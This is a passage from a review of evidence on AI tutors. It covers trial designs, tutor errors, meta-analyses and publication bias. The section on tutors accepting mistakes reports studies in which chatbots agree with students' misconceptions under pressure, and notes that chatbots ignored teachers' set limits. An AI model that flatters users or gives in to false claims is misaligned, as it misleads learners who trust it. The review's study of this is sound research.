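A better trial would follow four randomly chosen groups for several weeks. One would never have the tutor. Another would lose it without warning, and a third would lose it on the same day but know the date in advance. The fourth would get less and less help until it had none. After that, everyone would practise without AI and take several unaided tests, which would include a topic nobody had practised.

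| Explanation | Right after sudden removal | After weeks of equal practice without AI | On a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Scores drop, but much less with a warning | No difference from the never-assisted group | No difference |
| Lost practice | Scores drop, with or without a warning | The gap closes | Little difference, unless the topic builds on the old one |
| Lasting dependence | Scores drop, with or without a warning | A gap remains | Students give up sooner |

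Withdrawing the tutor gradually would show whether schools can avoid the drop. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) describes a programming tutor that already does something like this, giving less help as learners start making the relevant decisions themselves and more when they get stuck. It gave away the whole answer in one session in 16, compared with three in five for a tutor that simply did what learners asked. But students who get less help also practise more on their own, so if students did better under gradual withdrawal, the extra practice might be the reason.

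The trial would need about 390 students per group to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups, or 250 per group (1,000 in total) with a good pretest. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and detecting 0.1 SD would raise the total to 4,000. Because of practice effects, some students in each group should take only the last test. Keeping the never-assisted group away from ChatGPT would be hard, since many developers in the pilot studies didn't stay away for an hour.

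### If the tool is always there

Some people would reply that this dependence doesn't matter much, because the AI won't be taken away. Few people worry that accountants depend on spreadsheets. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) draws on the education researcher Roy Pea's distinction between scaffolding, support that a teacher eventually withdraws, and tools that people keep using. An unaided test is the right measure for scaffolding, but for a permanent tool it may measure a skill that nobody needs.

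This is a good argument for some tasks. *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that handing work to a tool isn't harmful in itself and can free people to focus on other things. The harm comes from handing over the work that an exercise is meant to teach. Liu and colleagues reply that students need fractions and reading to learn algebra and critical reading later, even if a machine can do the exercises. Shen and Tamkin make a similar point about programmers, who need to understand code to check what an AI has written.

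Researchers could test this reply by letting people who had practised with the AI and people who had practised without it all use it on harder work, such as solving algebra problems or debugging a program. If both groups did equally well, the loss of unaided skill would matter little for that kind of work. If the people who had practised with the AI did worse even with its help, permanent access would not have made up for what they hadn't learned.

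## Misconceptions: what happens when the tutor is wrong

Students can come away from an AI tutor believing something false. The tutor can cause this by stating something untrue, by accepting a student's mistake, or by giving a correct but incomplete explanation that the student then applies where it doesn't hold.

Incomplete explanations are the hardest to spot because every sentence in the transcript is true. Suppose a tutor explains that a heavy ball and a light ball fall at the same rate, but leaves out air resistance. The student will answer questions about falling balls correctly, but will predict that a sheet of paper will land at the same time as a book. A test will reveal this misconception only if it includes a case just outside what the tutor explained.

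### Wrong explanations that sound right

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked the feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. GPT-4 had the instructor's solutions, but 167 of its 2,389 feedback texts (7 percent) contained an error. The 70 students each received about 34 texts, so the average student got two or three with errors.

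Some of the errors were easy to notice. In feedback on a question about dogs and cats, GPT-4 mentioned birds and fish. Ten students also got feedback from GPT-4 that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the solution gave 30 cents.

Other errors were much more persuasive. One exercise used a variable that was 1 for households with children and 0 for households without. In 30 texts, GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A student who believed this would think the regression result gives the effect of each additional child, when it compares households with and without children. The explanation would have been right if the variable had counted children, which makes it hard for a beginner to doubt. Six other texts were incomplete because they discussed Pearson's and Spearman's correlations without mentioning that Spearman's also works for ordered categories.

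Most of the errors (137 of 167) were in feedback on wrong answers. By my calculation, about 11 percent of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6 percent of the feedback on right answers. Errors were therefore most likely to reach the students who most needed a correct explanation, and those students were probably the least able to recognize them. In a survey, 93 percent of respondents rated the feedback as useful. The researchers didn't test whether anyone had believed the errors.

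GPT-4 is an old model, and developers can catch some mistakes. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT each question ten times and kept the most common answer. This cut its error rate in intermediate algebra from 47 percent to 2 percent.

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 each of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory 100 times. On two questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. The model saw only screenshots and could reply only with a letter, so a tutor that reasons at length should do better. But a tutor with a consistent error would teach the same misconception to every student who asked.

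### When the tutor accepts a mistake

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested this with simulated students who stated a misconception and then pressed the tutor to agree. Some said their notes proved them right, some appealed to their own feelings by asking the tutor not to tell them they were wrong, and others defended the misconception with advanced jargon. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave in about 14 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 gave in most often to appeals to feelings (18 percent), and Claude to jargon (18 percent).

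The true rate may be higher, because it can be hard to tell a tactful correction from politely giving in. Two language models marked the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed. When the researchers checked 98 replies that both models had passed, they reclassified ten as failures. If that sample is representative, the overall rate is about 23 percent. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that more capable models tend to be less sycophantic, so newer tutors may do better.

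None of this shows what happens to students when the tutor is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from an older kind of software. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) studied students in an introductory programming course who explained in plain English what code did. A program marked each explanation right or wrong, and the researchers deliberately made some of the marks wrong to increase the number of errors. Students then answered altered versions of the same questions, for instance with "less than" changed to "greater than".

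| What the program did with a wrong answer | Chance of getting the altered question right, online survey | Chance of getting the altered question right, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it wrong | 37% | 40% |
| Marked it right | 16% | 29% |

These estimates adjust for differences between students and questions, because students chose what to write. In 60 percent of the cases where students failed the altered question after a wrongly accepted answer, they repeated their old mistake or made more mistakes. The program had shown them correct sample answers each time, but students who thought they were right spent less time reading these answers. A tutor can therefore show students a correct explanation without correcting their misconception.

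Wrongly rejecting a correct answer did less damage to understanding. It lowered later scores in the survey but not detectably in the interviews. Of 23 wrong answers that followed such a rejection, 22 still showed that the student understood the code. The students had mostly reworded their answers and made them too vague.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 university students fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot built to agree with their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot built to correct them. Students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one. Afterwards, 71 percent said they had noticed no difference between the two.

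Before and after each task, students judged statements about the problem and rated their confidence. The agreeing chatbot had no detectable effect on how many statements they judged correctly, but students did significantly worse with it when the researchers weighted answers by confidence. A test that only counted right answers would not have shown this. The loss seems to have been much smaller among frequent chatbot users, although 24 people are too few to be sure.

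A chatbot can also repeat a student's errors even if it wasn't designed to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked items in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. People who began with more mistakes got worse advice, and the more of their mistakes GPT-4o repeated, the worse their final rankings were. The researchers suggest that the model may simply reuse what is already in the conversation. They had withheld the expert ranking from it, so a tutor that has the correct solution should be less prone to repeating errors.

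### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which they planted false feedback in mathematics lessons. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner worked on 12 problems. Three groups received AI-written feedback, which was always wrong in one group, wrong half the time in another and never wrong in the third.

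| Feedback | Gain from pre-test to post-test | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not significant | |
| Never wrong | Significant | Significantly higher |
| Wrong half the time | Not significant | No significant difference |
| Always wrong | Significant | Significantly higher |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong gained more than those who got no feedback. They were also more confused and spent more time on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Feedback that is right half the time might be worse because learners can't simply dismiss it.

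That explanation is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing the false feedback, so they should have benefited more from it, but prior knowledge had no detectable effect on gains. The result for the half-wrong group is also uncertain. With about 63 learners per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 SD or more, so it could have missed a useful gain or a real loss.

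The pre-test and post-test used the same six questions, two for each of the three lessons. Repeating the questions can't explain the differences between the groups, since all four saw them twice. But the gains may only reflect learners working out those particular questions, and six questions can't show whether learners also picked up a false rule that would mislead them on other problems, so I would not conclude from this experiment that wrong feedback is harmless.

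### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology, who also worked on the programming study, led an experiment with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the researchers programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the material. The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. They could also press a button under each reply to report a problem, which earned them a small bonus.

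*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that participants had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who encountered none. Undetected errors also lowered participants' belief in their own abilities.

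Practice accuracy dropped more for women and for participants with less prior knowledge. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which can't protect someone who knows little about the subject. Others assumed the chatbot knew better.

The drop in accuracy is large, but participants solved these practice problems with the chatbot available. Someone who copied a false formula would get the problem wrong but might not believe the formula a week later. The 15 percent may also understate how often people noticed errors. In the programming study, 17 of the 36 survey participants later admitted that they hadn't reported every marking mistake they spotted.

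People can do far better when they only have to look for mistakes. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 cases (92 percent). They also rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76 cases, so part of their success came from general suspicion. These students had all taken or were taking a relevant course, whereas the people in the statistics lesson were trying to learn the material, as a tutor's users usually are.

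In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether shorter replies and expressions of uncertainty help learners notice a chatbot's errors. With shorter replies, learners caught more errors that involved faulty logic, but they didn't consult other sources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

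A chatbot that expresses doubt about every answer doesn't help learners decide which ones to check. In the terms used for students' confidence, it has no resolution. Learners may also distrust its correct explanations. A tutor would be more useful if it expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong, which requires its confidence to be reasonably accurate.

### How an average hides the harm

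Take the earlier example of a tutor that teaches mechanics well but explains friction wrongly. Suppose it raises the share of students who answer correctly by 5 percentage points on 28 of the 30 test questions, and lowers it by 20 points on the two about friction. The average change is

(28 × 5 − 2 × 20)/30 = 3.3 points

If test scores have an SD of 20 points, this average gain is 0.17 SD, well above the median in Kraft's collection of education trials. The gain would have been 5 points, or 0.25 SD, if the tutor had explained friction as well as it explained the other topics. In the total score, the harm therefore looks like a slightly less effective tutor. The average gain would disappear only if scores on the two friction questions fell by 70 points.

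Comparing the groups question by question, as in an analysis of differential item functioning, would reveal a drop this large. Suppose 60 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the tutored group answer one of the two questions correctly. Researchers who had chosen that question in advance would need about 95 students per group to detect the difference reliably. If they checked all 30 questions and corrected for the number of tests, they would need about 190 per group.

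A new misconception can also go unnoticed when the percentage of correct answers to a question doesn't change. Here is an invented question based on GPT-4's error in Munich. In a regression of holiday spending, a variable is 1 for households with children and 0 for those without, and its coefficient is −200 euros. What does this coefficient mean?

| Answer | Control group | Tutored group |
|---|---|---|
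| Households with children spend 200 euros less on average (correct) | 60% | 60% |
| Each additional child lowers spending by 200 euros | 15% | 32% |
| Households with children spend 200 euros on average | 13% | 4% |
| Having children makes no difference to spending | 12% | 4% |

Twice as many tutored students chose the false idea that the tutor taught. Evaluators would see this only by counting how many students chose each wrong option. Confidence ratings would show whether those students were sure of the idea or guessing.

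A multiple-choice test can detect a misconception only if one of its wrong options matches it. Published concept inventories cover misconceptions that students had before AI tutors existed, and a tutor may introduce others. A better approach is to try out the tutor first, have subject experts read the transcripts, and write questions in which each error they find leads to a particular wrong answer. For incomplete explanations, the experts would write questions about cases the explanation left out, such as the falling sheet of paper.

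Both groups should answer the questions chosen because the tutor got them wrong, and researchers should report those results separately from the main score. Including them in the main score would make the tutor look worse than it is, just as a test built around a program's lessons makes the program look better than it is.

### Do planted errors tell us about accurate tutors?

Current tutors make far fewer errors than the chatbots in these experiments. In the first Eedi trial, reviewers found only five factual errors in LearnLM's drafts, though they didn't check every draft. False content may not be the most common problem. *EduWild* (2026) examined 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up, and found that the chatbots ignored the teacher's planned steps or limits more often than they gave incorrect content.

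Planted-error experiments are still useful, but they measure the harm from an error that a student encounters, not the harm from using a typical tutor. In Li's statistics lesson, errors lowered accuracy on the practice problems by about 35 points. If a tutor made an error like that on one topic in a hundred, the average loss would be 0.35 points, which is too small for any realistic trial to detect.

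Each error may do more harm when errors are rare, because people who trust a tutor have less reason to check it. A student who has received 200 correct explanations will probably accept the next one. Participants in the statistics lesson who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors, and learners in the mathematics experiment rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong. However, the errors chosen for the statistics lesson bore directly on what people were learning, while many real errors are less important, such as a misread question that the student can easily correct.

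Rare errors also add up. Suppose a student has 40 tutoring sessions a year with eight tutor messages in each, and 0.14 percent of messages contain an error, the minimum rate for LearnLM's drafts. The student will see 320 messages and, if errors are independent, have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one error. Most of these errors would do little damage.

At a larger scale, even a very uncommon misconception affects many people. Suppose a tutor explains friction wrongly to 2 percent of its students, and half of them believe it. Among a million students, 10,000 would learn something false. If 60 percent of those students would otherwise have answered a question about friction correctly, the share of correct answers among all students would fall by

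0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 percentage points

A trial would need more than 100,000 students in each group to detect this reliably, even with a question written for the purpose.

Transcripts would make the drop much easier to detect if researchers could use them to identify the students who received the wrong explanation. The expected drop among those students would be 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, which researchers could detect by comparing about 40 of them with 40 others who had received a correct explanation of the same topic.

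The two groups would have to be alike, however. In Munich, GPT-4 made errors four times as often when responding to wrong answers, so students who received false explanations probably knew less to begin with. If researchers compared them with everyone else, they would wrongly attribute some of that difference to the tutor. Among students who gave the same wrong answer to the same question, researchers should compare those who received a false explanation with those who received a correct one. Language models often respond differently to the same message, so chance may largely determine which of these students were misled.

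## What the trials show together

Ten of the randomized trials in the earlier sections compared students who had an AI tutor with students who learned another way. The table lists them roughly from the most positive effect to the most negative.

| Students | AI tutor | Comparison | Who set the test | When | Effect of the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | PS2 Pal | Active class | The researchers | Right after a lesson | +0.63 SD |
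| GRE candidates | General-purpose models | Unrelated videos; human tutors | Former GRE question writers, for the trial | Right after an hour's tutoring | +0.31 SD; −0.03 SD |
| 19 universities | Tools designed by instructors | Classes without the tools | The courses | End of term | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Middlebury College | ChatGPT | Study without AI | The researchers | Right after; a week later | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
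| Sierra Leone, mathematics | Gemini | Usual lessons | Outside firm, for the trial | End of eight weeks | +0.26 SD |
| Nigeria, English | Copilot | No extra lessons | Experts, for the trial; the schools | End of six weeks | +0.24 SD; +0.21 SD |
| UK, mathematics | LearnLM, supervised | Human tutors; static hints | The Eedi platform | Minutes later | +5.5 points (not significant); +10.1 points |
| Tennessee, mathematics | Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons | The district's standard test | Each term for two years | +0.06 SD a year |
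| Turkey, mathematics | GPT Tutor; GPT Base | Textbook practice | Teachers | Right after each session | −0.01 SD; −0.19 SD |
| University of Maryland | Virtual Study Assistant | Courses without it | Instructors, as course grades | End of term | −0.29 SD |

(The GRE effects are the differences in points divided by a spread of about 20 points.)

Short trials with their own tests tend to find effects among the largest, and the two-year trial with a standard test found only 0.06 SD. But the Tennessee students also hardly used their tutor, and effects at the 19 universities were around 0.3 SD on ordinary course exams. The ten trials differ in too many ways to show which feature matters.

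Comparisons within a single trial are more informative than comparisons between trials. In the GRE trial, the AI tutors' effect was 0.34 SD larger when they were compared with unrelated videos than when they were compared with human tutors. In Turkey, giving GPT-4 the solutions and telling it to withhold them changed the effect by 0.18 SD. At Middlebury, the effect was 0.07 SD smaller after a week. In Nigeria, it was 0.03 SD smaller on the schools' own exam than on the trial's English test.

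The choice of comparison group therefore made the biggest difference. The last two numbers probably understate the usual effects of delay and of independent tests, because a week is a short delay and Gilbert and Soland found an average gap of 0.14 SD between researchers' tests and independent ones.

### An average of 14 experiments

Contractor and Reyes pooled 24 estimates from 14 other experiments and got an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They included only randomized experiments that tested students without AI and had a control group with neither AI nor a substitute, such as human tutoring or prepared hints. Each experiment also needed at least 50 participants, all students, and enough data to calculate an effect in SD and its standard error.

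The simplest way to pool results is to weight each experiment by 1/s², where s is its standard error. This is the best choice if every experiment has the same true effect. But there is no reason why Gemini in Sierra Leone and ChatGPT in a dental school should help equally. Contractor and Reyes therefore used a random-effects model, which assumes that true effects vary from one experiment to another with a standard deviation of τ (tau):

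weight = 1/(s² + τ²)

Researchers estimate τ from how much more the results vary than chance would explain. A rough recalculation from the effects and sample sizes that Contractor and Reyes list gives the same average and a τ of about 0.16 SD. At that τ, an experiment with a standard error of 0.05 counts 2.3 times as much in the average as one with a standard error of 0.20, compared with 16 times as much if τ were zero.

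Small experiments strongly influence the average, and they found much larger effects. The seven experiments with fewer than 200 students average 0.36 SD, while the seven larger ones average about 0.1 SD. Four of the small ones involved medical or dental students, who may gain more from ChatGPT than schoolchildren do. But the same pattern would appear if small experiments that found no effect tended to go unpublished.

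The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 is also only for the average effect. If τ is 0.16, most true effects lie between about −0.12 and 0.50 SD, and in about one case in eight, students would learn less with the AI than without it.

This pool includes only three of the ten trials in the table, those in Turkey, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. The rules exclude the Harvard trial because it compared the AI with active teaching. They also exclude the experiments with software developers and online volunteers, in which people who had used AI did worse when they worked on their own. The exclusions therefore don't all shift the average in the same direction.

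A control group without AI isn't always a fair comparison, either. In the Nigerian trial, the control group had no extra English lessons. Contractor and Reyes list a retention test for only one of the 14 experiments, so the 0.19 SD effect mostly reflects what students know soon after studying.

The trials covered here are few compared with the number in the field. AI Hub for Education's *Research Study Repository* listed 172 entries under randomized trials in December 2026, though some concern lesson planning or mental health rather than learning.

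### Better programs, no more knowledge

In one of the pooled experiments, Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave beginners at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java programming exercise. They randomly assigned students to use Iris (an AI tutor that guides students step by step), ordinary ChatGPT, or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither had learned more when tested under supervision without AI. Contractor and Reyes calculated that learning gains were 0.07 SD smaller with Iris and 0.01 SD smaller with ChatGPT than with no AI.

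The trial could still have missed a useful gain. Only 275 of the 452 students remained after exclusions. With about 92 in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(2/92) = 0.41 SD

before any adjustment for the pre-test. That is twice the pooled average. But an evaluator who had only the exercise scores would have reported that both tools worked.

### Why other averages are so much larger

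Most meta-analyses of AI in education report effects several times larger than 0.19 SD. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* pooled 52 studies and reported an effect of 1.193 (Hedges' g, an effect size in SD units with a small correction for sample size). A 2025 article by Wang and Fan reported an effect of 0.867 for ChatGPT on learning performance. These effects are four to six times Kraft's threshold for a large effect.

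The publisher, Springer Nature, has since retracted Wang and Fan's article. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they never responded when contacted about the problems.

An average will overstate learning if it includes work students did with AI's help. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), who taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. An AI code generator raised scores during training by 1.67 SD but changed scores on the unassisted test right afterwards by −0.05 SD. A meta-analysis that averaged the two would report 0.81 SD, close to Wang and Fan's figure.

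Weak comparison groups have a similar effect. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 from a set of 39 meta-analyses, all of which had reported substantial benefits. According to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), nursing students in one of the underlying studies spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI, while the comparison group had no study sessions. Another study measured whether chatting with a bot made students less anxious, not whether they learned.

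Weidlich and colleagues make this criticism more generally in *ChatGPT in education*, using a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues as their example. They argue that readers can't interpret an effect without knowing exactly what the AI group did, what the control group did instead, and whether the outcome measures learning. If the ChatGPT group also got new exercises and more feedback, those could have produced the gain.

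In *Color Me Confounded*, Alyssa Lawson and colleagues checked the studies behind the meta-analyses by Deng and colleagues and by Wang and Fan. They found that most of the comparisons were not between similar teaching with and without ChatGPT, as Ben Williamson summarizes in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. Deng and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either critique.

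The measured effects also vary with the type of test and the sample size. In *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* (2025), a meta-analysis of 21 studies, the average effect was 0.984 on researcher-made tests and 0.557 on standardized ones. It was 1.216 in small samples and around 0.5 in medium and large ones.

Publication bias could produce such a difference between small and large samples. Suppose a tutor's true effect is 0.10 SD, and many teams test it with 60 students each. The standard error is 2/√60 = 0.26 SD, so an estimate must exceed about 0.51 SD to be significant. If journals publish only significant gains, the published effects will average about 0.62 SD, about six times the true effect. O'Neill found that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

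Researchers can try to correct for this by estimating how much more likely significant results are to be published, or by checking whether effects shrink as studies get more precise. František Bartoš and colleagues applied such corrections to 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. The average effect fell by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* concludes that the evidence of a benefit in Wang and Fan's data alone disappears after correction.

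The match between 0.196 and Contractor and Reyes's 0.19 is partly luck, since Bartoš and colleagues included older AI and studies of very uneven quality. They estimate that the effect in a new study could be between −1.5 and 1.9 SD. The effects of real tutors surely don't differ that much, so most of this range probably comes from pooling studies that measured different things. Corrections can also be too large, because a small study may have a larger effect for a good reason, such as closer supervision.

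Not every meta-analysis shows signs of publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review of AI in mathematics learning that its team updates every two months, found weak evidence against such bias. Its fifth version pools 34 studies and gives an effect of 0.57. The bias-adjusted estimate in the 2026 paper is 0.50, but its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.72. Even a complete set of studies will overstate the average effect if many have weak control groups.

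*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, separates learning from work done with AI. The effect on learning was small, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on which study was left out, again with no sign of publication bias. O'Neill is now pooling 44 experiments he considers well designed, and his preliminary average is roughly zero.

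The intervals from Contractor and Reyes, from Bartoš and colleagues, and from the adjusted mathematics review all include an average effect of about 0.1 SD. That is also the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials, so AI tutors may on average be about as useful as a typical educational program, with large differences between tutors.

### Does steering students help?

Those differences could depend on how students use the AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave students the same AI but randomly steered some towards using it as a tutor. The steering raised later test scores in four of the six. The table also compares steered students with students who had no AI, where the pool of 14 experiments includes that comparison.

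| Subject | How researchers steered students | Compared with unsteered AI use | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | Tutor that withholds answers | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Econometrics | Written guidance | +0.22 SD | Not in the pool |
| Construction engineering | Structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD | +0.86 SD |
| Reading in secondary schools | Required note-taking | +0.13 to +0.14 SD | Not in the pool |
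| Java programming, Munich | Tutor that guides step by step | No detectable difference | −0.07 SD |
| Esperanto | Brief written guidance | No gain | −0.12 SD |

Steering usually helped, but only one of the four experiments in the pool with a no-AI comparison found that steered students learned more than students without AI. That experiment, in construction engineering, had 95 students in three groups, so its estimate of 0.86 SD is probably much too high. In the experiment in Turkey, steering only prevented a loss.

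The two failures suggest that changing how students use AI isn't enough. In Franco and colleagues' (2026) Esperanto experiment, guidance made students less likely to paste in questions but did not raise their exam scores. Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions, which may have cancelled out any benefit from using it more thoughtfully.

Restricting access can also reduce the benefit of a tutor. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave university students in Berlin an AI tutor for two economics readings. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Students who first had to read by themselves for ten minutes scored only 0.13 SD higher, and this difference was not statistically significant.

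Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed 52 papers with causal evidence, also conclude that students do better when they use AI to understand material than when they have it do the work for them. This is reasonable advice for students, but the comparison with no AI matters more to someone choosing a tutor, and there is much less evidence on it.

### Which instruments detect which harms

A trial can measure the average gain perfectly and still miss false confidence, dependence and misconceptions. The next table shows which of these harms each instrument can detect and how many of the ten trials reported using it.

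| Instrument | False confidence | Dependence | Misconceptions | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score on an unassisted test | Could, if students also predict their scores | Detects weaker skills, but not giving up sooner | Cannot | 9 |
| Students' ratings of their knowledge or performance | Could, if the scale matches the test | Cannot | Cannot | 2 |
| Stated probability that each answer is right | Detects it | Cannot | Could, if wrong options match known errors | 0 |
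| Count of students choosing each wrong option | Could, with confidence ratings | Cannot | Detects those that match an option | 0 |
| Unassisted test after a delay | Could, if students predict their scores | Could, if both groups first practise equally without AI | Could, if researchers count wrong options | 1 |
| Questions on a topic that students haven't practised | Could, with confidence ratings | Could, if researchers record when students give up | Could, if they cover cases the tutor left out | 1 |
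| Time before giving up on an unaided problem | Cannot | Detects giving up sooner | Cannot | 0 |
| Chat logs | Cannot | Could, with an unassisted test | Could, if researchers test the students who saw errors | 7 |

The Maryland trial is the exception in the first row because its outcome was the course grade. Students rated themselves in the Turkey and Middlebury trials, and only the Middlebury trial included another test after a delay. Only the Eedi trial had questions on a new topic. Its questions were also diagnostic, but the researchers reported only whether students answered correctly, not which wrong options they chose.

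None of the ten trials could therefore have detected all three harms. The cheapest complete set keeps the unassisted test and adds the following:

- Students state the probability that each answer is right. At five seconds per answer, this takes less than two minutes on a 20-question test.
- About five of the questions have wrong options based on errors that experts found in the tutor's transcripts during a pilot. Researchers then count how many students in each group choose each option. This takes the experts' time but none of the students'.
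- Students get one hard problem of a kind that neither group has practised, with permission to stop whenever they like. A computer records how long they try, up to five minutes.
- Both groups take a short second test, again with a hard problem, several weeks after the tutor is gone and they have returned to the same lessons.

The second test is the hardest addition to arrange because it takes another lesson and some students will be absent. It is also the only addition that can distinguish lasting dependence from a temporary drop, and it works only if the control group still has no tutor. Li and colleagues gave their control classes the AI tools after one term, so a later test would have compared two groups that had both used them. Researchers who promise the tutor to everyone should run the second test before giving it to the control group.

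These additions need a fairly large trial. With about 450 individually assigned students per group, researchers could reliably detect a 5-point increase in overconfidence, a loss of 0.2 SD in unaided skill, or a 10-point drop on a question chosen in advance. Trials that assign whole classes would need several times as many students, but the Sierra Leone trial already tested more than 1,400.
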